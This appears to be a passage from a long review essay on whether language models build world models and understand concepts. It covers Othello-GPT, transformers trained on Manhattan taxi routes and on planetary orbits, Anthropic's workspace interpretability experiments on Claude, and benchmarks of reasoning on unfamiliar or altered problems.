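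Singh and colleagues tried to describe each neuron by a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer (which they number 5), trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a particular move legal, such as a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, switching off the neurons for one pattern cut the probability of the move to below a tenth of its former value in 34% of cases where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% where a different pattern did. These neurons therefore matter, but in most cases something else in the network kept the probability from falling that far. Nanda and colleagues had already noticed that late in the game the network often identifies the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of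 the board is complete. It may be taking a shortcut, because most empty squares are legal moves at that stage of the game.

Some researchers take this "bag of heuristics" as evidence that the network has no coherent world model. I don't think that follows from the rules alone, because many local rules could still combine to represent the board consistently. Researchers would need a separate test to find out whether they do.

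### How to predict well without a map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a new test of whether a model tracks the state of a world, because the usual test, which checks whether each next move is legal, proves little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, players drop discs until the board is full, and any column with room left is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet it makes a legal move more than 99% of the time. Two very different boards can allow the same next moves, and only a long series of moves would reveal the difference.

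Their tests therefore compare longer continuations. The compression test gives a model two different histories that lead to the same state and checks whether it allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are valid after only one of them.

The Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 98% on compression and at least 99% on distinction, so a patchwork of local rules can produce nearly consistent behaviour. The version trained on championship games scored 0% on compression. When the researchers replaced a tenth of its moves with random legal ones, it completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the version trained on random games. Experts reach only a narrow range of positions, which may be why the network learned less about the rules from their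 games.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

For a more realistic world, Vafa and colleagues used a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They generated routes between the start and end points of real taxi rides and wrote each one as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. They trained separate transformers on the shortest routes, on routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and on random walks through the city. The training data included no map. During some rides, the researchers forced detours by replacing the model's turn with a random legal one.

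| Training routes | Next turn legal | Location correct by probe | Compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | about 100% | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path 97% of the time between pairs of places it had not seen together. But replacing one turn in ten ruined nearly all its routes, so that score and the legal turns alone are not enough to show that it had learned the layout of Manhattan.

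The researchers also drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. They started from the real intersections and added a false street only when one of the model's routes required it. This map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass above others. To check whether occasional random errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model was very far from recovering the street map.

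Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internals of the same random-walk model and found a much better map than its routes had suggested. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify when the taxi was there with at least 90% accuracy. They could also "teleport" the taxi by editing its encoded position to an intersection next to the destination. For 99.3% of the intersections they could test, the model then made the correct final turn in at least one case. To look for streets, they inserted the pattern for one intersection, fed in a move, and checked which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct neighbour ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. A separate part of the activations works like a compass pointing to the destination. When they removed it, the taxi kept making legal turns but rarely reached distant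 destinations.

Beckmann and colleagues argue that the model loses track of the taxi's position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns in a small part of its activations, so each pattern partly activates others. Normally the correct pattern is by far the strongest. But Vafa and colleagues' map used trips between places typically 32 moves apart, while trips in training started about nine moves from their destination. When a taxi has been driving for a long time and is still far from its goal, the signal for its true position weakens, and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model then proposes a turn that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. Removing the interference cut the probability of illegal turns by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure. The failed compression tests have a similar explanation.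 Beckmann and colleagues could read the correct shared intersection from the activations in all 146 pairs of histories they examined, including the 94 that failed.

I find this convincing for the random-walk model, mainly because repairing the position signal also corrects the turns. An impossible map drawn from a model's behaviour therefore doesn't prove that its internal map is impossible. But this was already the most robust of the three models, and the detailed analysis provides less evidence about the two that collapsed after a few detours. An accurate internal map is also of little use to a passenger if the model can't follow it. Training may help with that. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression scores on the shortest-route data when models learn to predict several turns ahead instead of one.

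### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be from the fact that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses with a force,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as how hard the sun pulls. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same step.

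They trained it on ten million simulated solar systems, giving it the positions of the planets at regular intervals. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (the maximum is 1). They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its predictions of the remaining forces were poor, though a network that already represented masses and distances should have needed few examples. On a larger set of systems, the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces and got a different one for each of five samples. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law all five times.

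A planet's own mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the size of the force can't be worked out from the path alone. The researchers had partly allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the paths do depend on both, and the formula was still nonsense. The network seems to have found something that predicts positions but is no use for forces.

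Their results for Othello are more mixed. When they trained networks further on small sets of board positions with made-up labels, the networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even when the boards differed. This fits the idea that a network learns as much of the board as its task needs. But what a network learned about the board by predicting moves was evidently of some use for other tasks. A transformer first trained to predict moves could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for one trained on that task from scratch.

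*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) replies that the orbit network lacked some very general assumptions, not the ability to learn physics. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network each bin as a separate token, so it had no built-in information about which bins were close together in space. The paper found that transformers could learn a Newtonian model when given assumptions such as that space is smooth and that the next moment depends mainly on the last few. The number of past moments the network could use also affected which kind of model it learned. The original result therefore shows that a network can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, but not that transformers are incapable of learning it.

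Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three commercial reasoning models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received a planet's path, with the force at 10 of its 450 points, and had to predict the force at the rest. Within one solar system only the distance changes, so an inverse-square formula would have been enough to do this. Newton's law must appear many times in these models' training text, yet most of their answers were poor. The prompt did not tell them that the numbers were forces, so the test partly measured whether they could recognise when the law applies. It covered only five solar systems, and those models are now well out of date.

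### Running a model forward

None of this shows that a network can use its world model to look ahead. The taxi model comes closest. When Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection and fed in a move, the activations usually shifted to the correct neighbouring intersection, which amounts to predicting where one move would lead. But the taxi model can choose each turn by combining the legal moves with the compass, without working out the route in advance.

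The evidence for looking ahead is better in chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program. They found that it represents the best moves later in the game and that, in some positions, its choice of move depends on them. The network is a transformer, but it takes a board as input and is not a language model. The result shows that a transformer can learn to look ahead within a single pass through its layers, but a language model might not learn this from text.

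### Places and dates in ordinary text

Othello-GPT and the taxi model were trained only on moves, so a model trained on internet text may not represent the world as neatly. The best-known study of this question is *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), in which Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained simple probes on the activations of Llama 2, an open model released that year. They could read a city's approximate latitude and longitude from the activations for its name, and a historical event's date from the activations for that event.

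Li, Viégas and Wattenberg warn that the network may not have learned such a map, in their sense of the word. Nearby cities tend to appear in the same texts, so simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Benesh, who found the spatial structure of Middle-earth in the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. In Othello, by contrast, no weighted sum of the moves gives the colour of a disc, so the network has to compute it.

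A model can also represent a map of fixed facts more easily than it can track a changing situation. Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of tracking in ordinary language models in 2024, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information to fix the seating. But when two sets of statements left the same arrangements open, it passed the compression test in only 21% of cases. In the others, it accepted a further statement after one set and rejected it after the other. This shows that a model can reliably get the right answer without treating equivalent descriptions as equivalent, though GPT-4 is old now and the result shouldn't be read as a limit on current models.

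### The claim that there is no world model at all

The computational psychologist Elan Barenholtz argues that language models contain no model of the world and store no facts. In *LLMs show that perception doesn't reveal reality*, he writes that a language model produces one word at a time, feeding each word back in to produce the next, and that the brain works in a similar way. Barenholtz knows about the findings on the Othello board and on latitudes and longitudes, but doubts the assumption behind the usual interpretation of them. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said that "the world is its own best model", and argues that the purpose of a brain is to produce useful behaviour. If the senses already carry enough information to reconstruct the world, the brain could use that information to guide behaviour directly, without first building a model.

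Arguing that a network has no internal model because it writes word by word would be a version of the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner describe. The doubt about probes is more serious, since probes alone don't show that a network uses the information they find, and a sceptic can reasonably maintain that doubt about the latitudes and longitudes. But in the Othello experiment, changing one disc on the internal board changed the predicted moves to fit the new board, and in the taxi experiment, moving the taxi on the internal map changed its next turn. These networks have and use world models in the minimal sense, so the claim that such networks never do is false.

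Brooks's advice also suits a robot better than a language model. A robot can look again to check where the door is, but Othello-GPT has only a list of moves, which doesn't include the colours of the discs. Computing the colours first is a sensible way to find the legal moves.

Barenholtz may still be right about what such models are for. In Barenholtz's view, perception presents what we can do in the world rather than the world itself, and the networks show something like this. Vafa and colleagues found that Othello networks tend to lump together boards with the same legal moves. In the taxi model, intersections that offer the same turns have more similar patterns than intersections that are close together on the map. If the model mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits, it will still make a legal turn.

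## Concepts and silent reasoning inside a large model

Researchers who study Othello-GPT know in advance what its world contains. But a chatbot's model deals with almost anything people write about. Nobody has a list of what it might represent, so researchers have to find its concepts before they can test how it uses them.

### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a large model represents a token as a list of thousands of activations. A single activation often responds to several unrelated things, so concepts correspond better to directions, which are patterns across many activations. In a model with only three activations, for example, the direction for "bridge" might be (0.6, 0, −0.8). We measure how much "bridge" there is in the activations (3, 5, −4) by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results: 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 5 + (−0.8) × (−4) = 5. Adding a positive multiple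 of a direction to the activations increases the amount of that concept in them. Schiffman's direction for grammatical number was of this kind.

A space with thousands of dimensions has room for far more directions than dimensions, provided the directions can overlap slightly. The overlap does little harm if only a few concepts are active at a time, though it can cause errors like the taxi model's confusion between intersections. So researchers try to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary, which an algorithm learns from the activations. They then look at the texts in which a direction is most active to work out what it represents.

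In May 2024, researchers at Anthropic did this with Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of directions. One was the Golden Gate Bridge pattern mentioned earlier, which responds to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, even though the algorithm had learned its dictionary from text alone. When the researchers held this direction at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model what its physical form was, it answered that it was the bridge.

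A Japanese sentence and a photograph share no string of characters, so this direction represents something closer to the bridge than to its English name. This is good evidence that the model has a concept of the bridge, which is the simplest of Beckmann and Queloz's levels of understanding. Amplifying the direction shows that it affects what the model writes. But a model that describes itself as a bridge isn't working normally, so we learn little from the experiment about how the model uses the concept to answer ordinary questions.

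### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, studied more ordinary processing in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for representations that a model could put into words if asked, then tested what else the model does with them. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the final activations by a fixed matrix, U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can apply U to an earlier layer too, but this often gives nonsense, because the remaining layers would have transformed the activations first. The Jacobian lens estimates the effect of those remaining layers. Suppose that raising one activation at layer ℓ by 0.01 raises one of the final activations by 0.03. The ratio is 3, and a table of such ratios for every pair of activations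 (strictly, for infinitely small changes) is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these matrices:

J(ℓ) = mean of ∂**h**(final, t′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, t)

Here **h**(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ for the token at position t. The average runs over a thousand prompts, over all positions t, and over the same or any later position t′. To read a particular list of activations **h** at layer ℓ, they computed

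lens(**h**) = softmax(U · norm(J(ℓ) · **h**))

where norm rescales the numbers to a standard size.

In any one prompt, a change in the activations might make the model more likely to say "Paris" for reasons specific to that prompt. Averaging over many prompts leaves mostly the general tendency of an activation pattern to make the model say a word, now or later. This gives a ranked list of tokens, called the readout, for each position and layer. For example, the researchers told Claude to copy out a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits. Mid-sentence, the readout contained "orange", along with "thoughts" and "imagine". When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout contained "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". Claude wrote only the sentence about the painting.

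The lens also provides a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues define the "J-space" as all the activation patterns formed by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. They call it a workspace, after a theory of the human brain. The workspace accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, and it carries little recognisable content in the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, its content shifts to the word the model is about to write.

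### Reporting a thought

When the researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the readout just before the answer. To test whether the answer depended on it, they swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the activations:

**h**′ = **h** + V(**c**′ − **c**), with **c** = V⁺**h**

The two columns of V are the directions for "soccer" and "rugby". V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amount of each in **h**, and **c**′ is those two amounts swapped. Everything in **h** outside those two directions is unchanged. After the swap, Claude said it had thought of rugby.

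This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a fuller representation of each concept without the lens. They recorded the activations just before Claude's reply to "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part inside the workspace, which typically carried only 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then repeated the swaps with each part, scaled to the same strength. Swapping the workspace part put the new concept among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the lens's own directions. When they also held the workspace at its original values, swapping the remainder had no effect.

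So most of Claude's representation of rugby has almost no effect on whether it says "rugby". A probe trained on that part might well identify the concept, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe had found what the model uses to answer.

The researchers also tested whether Claude could report an implanted thought by telling it that they might have put one in its activations and asking what, if anything, it detected. When they added the direction for "lightning" while Claude was reading the question, it said that the thought was about lightning. Claude named the implanted concept on most trials. The word did not appear earlier in the reply, so the added direction was not just making Claude say "lightning" at every opportunity. Adding the part of a concept outside the workspace produced few such reports, even at several times the strength.

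This is good evidence that Claude can name what is in its workspace, but weaker evidence that it can tell when someone has interfered with it. When the researchers implanted nothing but began Claude's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, Claude's most likely next word was "elephant". That word had appeared in the readout while Claude read the question, so even in this false report, Claude named a concept that was in its workspace.

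A model may also know little about its own methods. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache cite earlier research in which a language model's account of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had added them. They note that people also make up explanations of their own mental processes, so this failing doesn't sharply distinguish models from us.

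### Steps that the model doesn't write down

Completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires working out that the animal is a spider and then recalling that spiders have eight legs. Claude answers "8" straight away, but "spider" appears in the readout at intermediate layers. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant", Claude answered "6". Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer for the new concept 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

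Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, which suggests that Claude had identified the animal before it computed the number of legs. If Claude took no middle step, and the direction for "ant" simply contained some of the direction for "six", both swaps should have started to work at the same layers.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind ran into this same problem in an independent replication, described in the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), which Anthropic invited. He repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model, and reproduced what he considers the core findings. But on the questions with a middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. He suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs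 like France and Paris, whose representations are closely related. He accepts the result for Claude because of the difference in layers.

Claude also silently carries out longer calculations. Given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 writes only "49", but 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the readout in turn at successively later layers. In another test, Claude had to finish a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the readout contained "fight", and Claude wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme had changed from "coming" to "morning", which shows that Claude was choosing words to suit an ending it hadn't reached yet. This is better evidence than the taxi rides that a language model can look ahead. Nanda could not reproduce the poetry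 and arithmetic results on Qwen, possibly because of a mistake in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

The results with France and China bear most directly on understanding. The researchers gave Claude prompts about the capital of France, its language and its continent, and made the same internal swap of "France" for "China" each time. Claude answered with Beijing, Chinese and Asia. If it had stored these facts as separate strings of likely words, there would be no single place to make such a change. Claude seems to have one representation of the country that several computations can use, which is roughly what Beckmann and Queloz mean by linking concepts as the facts link them.

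The swap doesn't always work. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap. Either Claude handles small numbers outside the workspace or the lens has the wrong directions for them, but the experiment doesn't show which.

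### What survives without the workspace

Much of what Claude does bypasses the workspace. The researchers showed it passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. When asked which language a passage was in, Claude said French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when told to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, and it could still spot a French sentence inserted into the text.

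Line lengths gave a similar result. Claude can continue a text whose lines break at about the same width, so it must keep track of their length. No numbers appeared in the readout while it did this, and swapping numbers in the workspace did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how many characters a line had, numbers appeared. For one passage Claude answered "46", and after they swapped the forties for the sixties, it answered "65". Claude had the information throughout, but the information entered the workspace only when Claude had to state it or do something new with it.

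Dehaene and Naccache describe a further experiment, inspired by tests of conscious control in people. Claude reads a text that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and has to name either the country it implies or a different one. With "France" removed from the early workspace layers, Claude could still name France. But when it was supposed to name another country, it said "France" about five times as often as before. Claude apparently needs the early representation only to avoid giving the obvious answer.

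Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the workspace as a whole. At each token, they removed the ten most active lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words Claude was about to say. Claude still wrote fluently and did about as well as before at judging whether sentences were grammatical, telling positive from negative reviews, finding answers in a passage and answering multiple-choice exam questions. But on questions with an unstated middle step, the strongest suppression reduced its accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Its analogies, summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

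The suppressed model would perform almost normally on a grammar test and a multiple-choice exam, even though it could no longer combine two facts without writing anything down. Those tests measure something real, but a good score on them is poor evidence of flexible reasoning.

Writing out steps can partly replace the workspace. On school mathematics problems, suppressing the workspace hurt Claude's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer immediately, presumably because it could read the intermediate results in its own text.

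Exactly which tasks need the workspace is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues describe simple factual recall as automatic, yet trivia questions without answer options were among the tasks on which performance fell. They admit that they cannot predict whether a model will use the workspace for a given task.

### Compared with the brain

According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel without our awareness. We become conscious of a piece of information when it enters a shared workspace, which can hold very little at once and makes its contents available to all these processes. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the best-known neural version of the theory, see close parallels in Claude. The contents of its workspace are reportable, limited and available for many uses, and they matter more for deliberate reasoning than for routine tasks. No one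 designed the model to work like this. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and language models may both have developed a workspace because both need to reuse intermediate results.

Dehaene and Naccache also list what Claude lacks. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace with loops of activity, so a person can keep thinking about something without saying or seeing anything. A transformer passes activations through its layers in one direction and then stops until the next token. Its many layers allow some successive steps, and it can feed its own words back in, but it has no activity of its own between inputs. Claude also has no body, and so no location and no signals of pleasure or pain. It has no lasting memory of episodes, since a conversation leaves its weights unchanged. They conclude that it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time.

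In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly and more or less completely, which neuroscientists call ignition. Dehaene and Naccache did not find this in the first draft of the study, so Gurnee and colleagues tested for something like it. They mixed the inputs for two countries, such as "France" and "China", in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the proportions fairly smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, the activations settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated in the model.

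About 25 directions are active in Claude's workspace at once, but many of them are facets of one idea, so the number isn't directly comparable to the three or four items that people can usually hold in mind. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in its workspace at any point, and one or two at any single layer. When the words were all animals, the workspace soon filled with animal names, including some that Claude hadn't read yet. After the list switched to colours, most of the animal names disappeared within a few words.

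Patrick Butlin and colleagues, in the same external commentary, doubt that the experiments have yet found a single workspace. They accept that some of Claude's representations are available for report and reasoning while others are not. But representations useful for arithmetic and those useful for creative writing might have become available through separate mechanisms and have little influence on one another. The lens would still detect both, because it detects any representation that tends to affect later words. Butlin and colleagues see some signs of a single workspace, such as parts of the network that specialise in passing workspace contents from one token to the next, but consider them inconclusive.

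Whether Claude understands depends less on whether these representations form one workspace than on whether Claude reasons with them. The spider and rhyme experiments are fairly strong evidence that it does. Whether Claude also has experiences is a separate question. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just is having it in such a workspace. Butlin and colleagues remain highly uncertain, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

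### The limits of looking inside

The lens can identify only concepts that have their own single token. It also lists concepts without showing how the model connects them. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could produce the same list, though someone who confused them would understand neither. Claude must represent the difference somewhere if it answers questions about such sentences correctly, but this method would not reveal how. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that some readouts make no sense to them. They also don't know what causes a concept to enter the workspace.

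Better tools may remove some of these limits. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report an improved lens that discards the noisiest parts of the average and finds intermediate steps more reliably. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) introduces a method that turns activations into sentences instead of lists of words. These sentences can express how concepts relate, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that such methods can also produce plausible descriptions of things that aren't in the activations.

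A lens can't settle the older disputes about meaning. Calling a direction "spider" is the researchers' interpretation, which they can support by showing that the direction has the right effects on the model's answers, such as making it answer that the animal has eight legs. Someone who thinks a word must connect to actual spiders to mean "spider" will still want to know what makes the direction about spiders.

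The teams that build these tools have also stopped making a full explanation their main aim. Jack Lindsey, who supervised the workspace study, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's team had long worked towards fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year it had shifted towards research that could help with AI safety within about 18 months, partly because developers increasingly need to investigate and catch unwanted behaviour in current models. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The existing tools show only part of what a model does, so failing to find a mechanism for an ability is only weak evidence that the model lacks one. Looking inside models is still becoming more important, because newer ones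 can do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

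## Reasoning about problems not seen in training

Claude combines two facts to say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, but both are common in text and the question is easy. Sceptics expect models to do much worse on problems unlike those in their training data. Millière and Buckner describe this hypothesis in statistical terms, as the claim that language models mostly succeed at interpolation and do not extrapolate reliably. Interpolation is prediction where the training data include many similar cases, and extrapolation is prediction where the data offer little or no support. Marcus likewise predicts in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* that "performance declines as one strays further and further from familiar problems".

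Whether a problem resembles those in a model's training data depends on how we measure similarity. "Tom has 7 apples and buys 4" has nearly the same wording as "Tom has 7 apples and eats 4", but it is solved by addition, like a problem about combining two distances. If a sceptic decides which problems are similar only after seeing which ones a model solves, the hypothesis that models solve only problems similar to their training data predicts nothing. A useful test therefore specifies in advance what is new about its problems.

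### New combinations of known parts

Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". Researchers use recombination tests to check for this ability, keeping certain combinations out of a network's training data. As we saw with grammar, transformers trained this way could put known words into familiar structures but mostly failed on new structures, partly because of quirks in the answer format.

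Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that Lake and Baroni (2023) trained on many small invented languages instead of one large dataset, so that it had to learn how to work out a new language from a few examples. In one such language, "dax" might mean a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots, so the learner has to infer that "wif fep" means three green dots. The network was as accurate as people on new languages and made similar mistakes. Critics then found that it failed on trivial variations, such as more repetitions than it had seen in training, and that its success depended on which meaning was paired with which label. A rule for repeating things should work for any number of repetitions, so the network seems to have learned something narrower. But people aren't perfectly systematic either, and whether the network counts as systematic depends partly on whether we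 compare it with a person or with an ideal rule-follower.

Ordinary language models have at least one mechanism suited to new combinations. Suppose a text states that Alice lives in Paris and Bob lives in Rome. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that a model adds the same label, a list of numbers, to its activations for Alice and Paris, and a different label to those for Bob and Rome. It can then find Alice's city by matching the labels. Since the labels do not depend on which names or cities are used, this should also work for a person and a city that never appeared together in training.

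### From memorising to a rule

The clearest case of a network that stopped relying on memory is the small one that learned addition modulo 113. Researchers call its sudden improvement "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz recount that someone discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. A network's internal complexity usually falls during grokking, apparently because the network replaces its memorised examples with something more compact.

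Once the network has added two numbers a and b as angles, it still has to choose an answer. In effect, it gives each candidate c a score:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

Here k is the number of full turns that the angle makes as the numbers run from 0 to 113, and the network adds up the scores for several values of k. For 55 + 71, the correct answer is 13, because 126 − 13 = 113 and every angle comes out as a whole number of turns. Two values of k, chosen here for illustration, are enough to show why one would not do:

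| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.391 |
| 61 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.108 |

The correct answer, 13, is the only one that scores highly with both k = 1 and k = 40. With k = 1 alone, 14 scores almost as well, and with k = 40 alone, 61 does.

The network received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 55 comes just before 56, so it had to discover the arrangement that makes one sum similar to another. That is a reason not to dismiss the result as interpolation, even though each test sum used numbers that the network had seen in other sums. Grokking shows that training can turn memorised cases into a rule. The result doesn't establish how often this happens in a chatbot's model, which sees most of its training text far fewer times than the 10,000 passes that the small network needed.

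### Familiar problems with a change

One way to test the sceptical hypothesis on full-sized models is to alter problems they already solve. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) varied the names and numbers in school word problems, which lowered most models' scores somewhat. Adding an irrelevant remark reduced accuracy much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

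Nearly every number in a school problem is there for a reason, so it isn't absurd for the models to look for a use for the five. Still, the hypothesis predicts this kind of mistake, in which a model follows a habit that works on familiar problems instead of the wording of the new one.

Researchers at Apple later tested models on longer versions of the same puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving n discs from one peg to another takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023 moves and fifteen take 32,767. Reasoning models from early 2025 solved small versions but failed on larger ones, although the same method works for any number of discs. Critics replied that the full answers exceeded the models' output limits, and that some of the other puzzles in the study had no solution. Marcus finds these replies unconvincing. But the test can't show whether a model stopped using the right method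 or just lost track of the moves, and a person writing out thousands of moves would probably make a mistake somewhere too.

*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a harder and more recent test in physics. It has 63 problems that ask for the derivation of a published result and 43 that change one of the conditions in a published study. In one changed problem, two special points that were separate in the original study merge. Some of the original quantities become infinite there, so the solver has to derive new limits. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol completely solved 68% of the published derivations and 74% of the changed problems, while Qwen3.7-Max solved 52% and 19%.

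The two sets are not original and changed versions of the same problems, and they cover different mixes of subjects, so the difference between a model's two scores is hard to interpret. Comparing the models is more informative. Their scores were fairly close on published results and very far apart on changed conditions, which suggests that the weakness Marcus describes is severe in some current models and slight or absent in others. With search and computing tools, Qwen's score on the changed problems rose to 40%. Across all five models in the study, tools cut calculation errors from 123 to 67, but conceptual errors stayed at a similar level.

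### Correct definitions, wrong applications

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to write in that scheme, its lines didn't rhyme, and it then seemed to recognise this. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of failure "potemkin understanding", after the Potemkin villages, which were only façades.

The paper argues that exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in relatively few and orderly ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will write every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions S can therefore be enough to test a person's understanding. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on whether a poem x is a haiku, 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't, and let f(x) be the verdict given by a person's understanding of "haiku". If f agrees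 with f* on everything in S, it agrees everywhere. A model might go wrong in ways that no person does, in which case it could pass the same exam without having the concept.

To look for such cases, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models had to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit one so that it did or didn't qualify. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed on 40% each of the producing and editing tasks. The reported failure rate for recognising examples was 55%, but that figure is scaled so that random guessing counts as 100%.

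*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, undoes this kind of doubling. Without the doubling, the models got a little over a quarter of the yes-or-no questions wrong, while guessing would get half wrong. That is still a high error rate for someone who has just given a correct definition.

The claim that these failures are unlike human ones is less secure. Mancoridis and colleagues support it with examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make, rather than with people's scores on the same tasks. But students also learn definitions they can't apply. The researchers partly anticipated this objection by also requiring several correct applications before they credited a model with a concept, but models that met this requirement did only modestly better on further questions.

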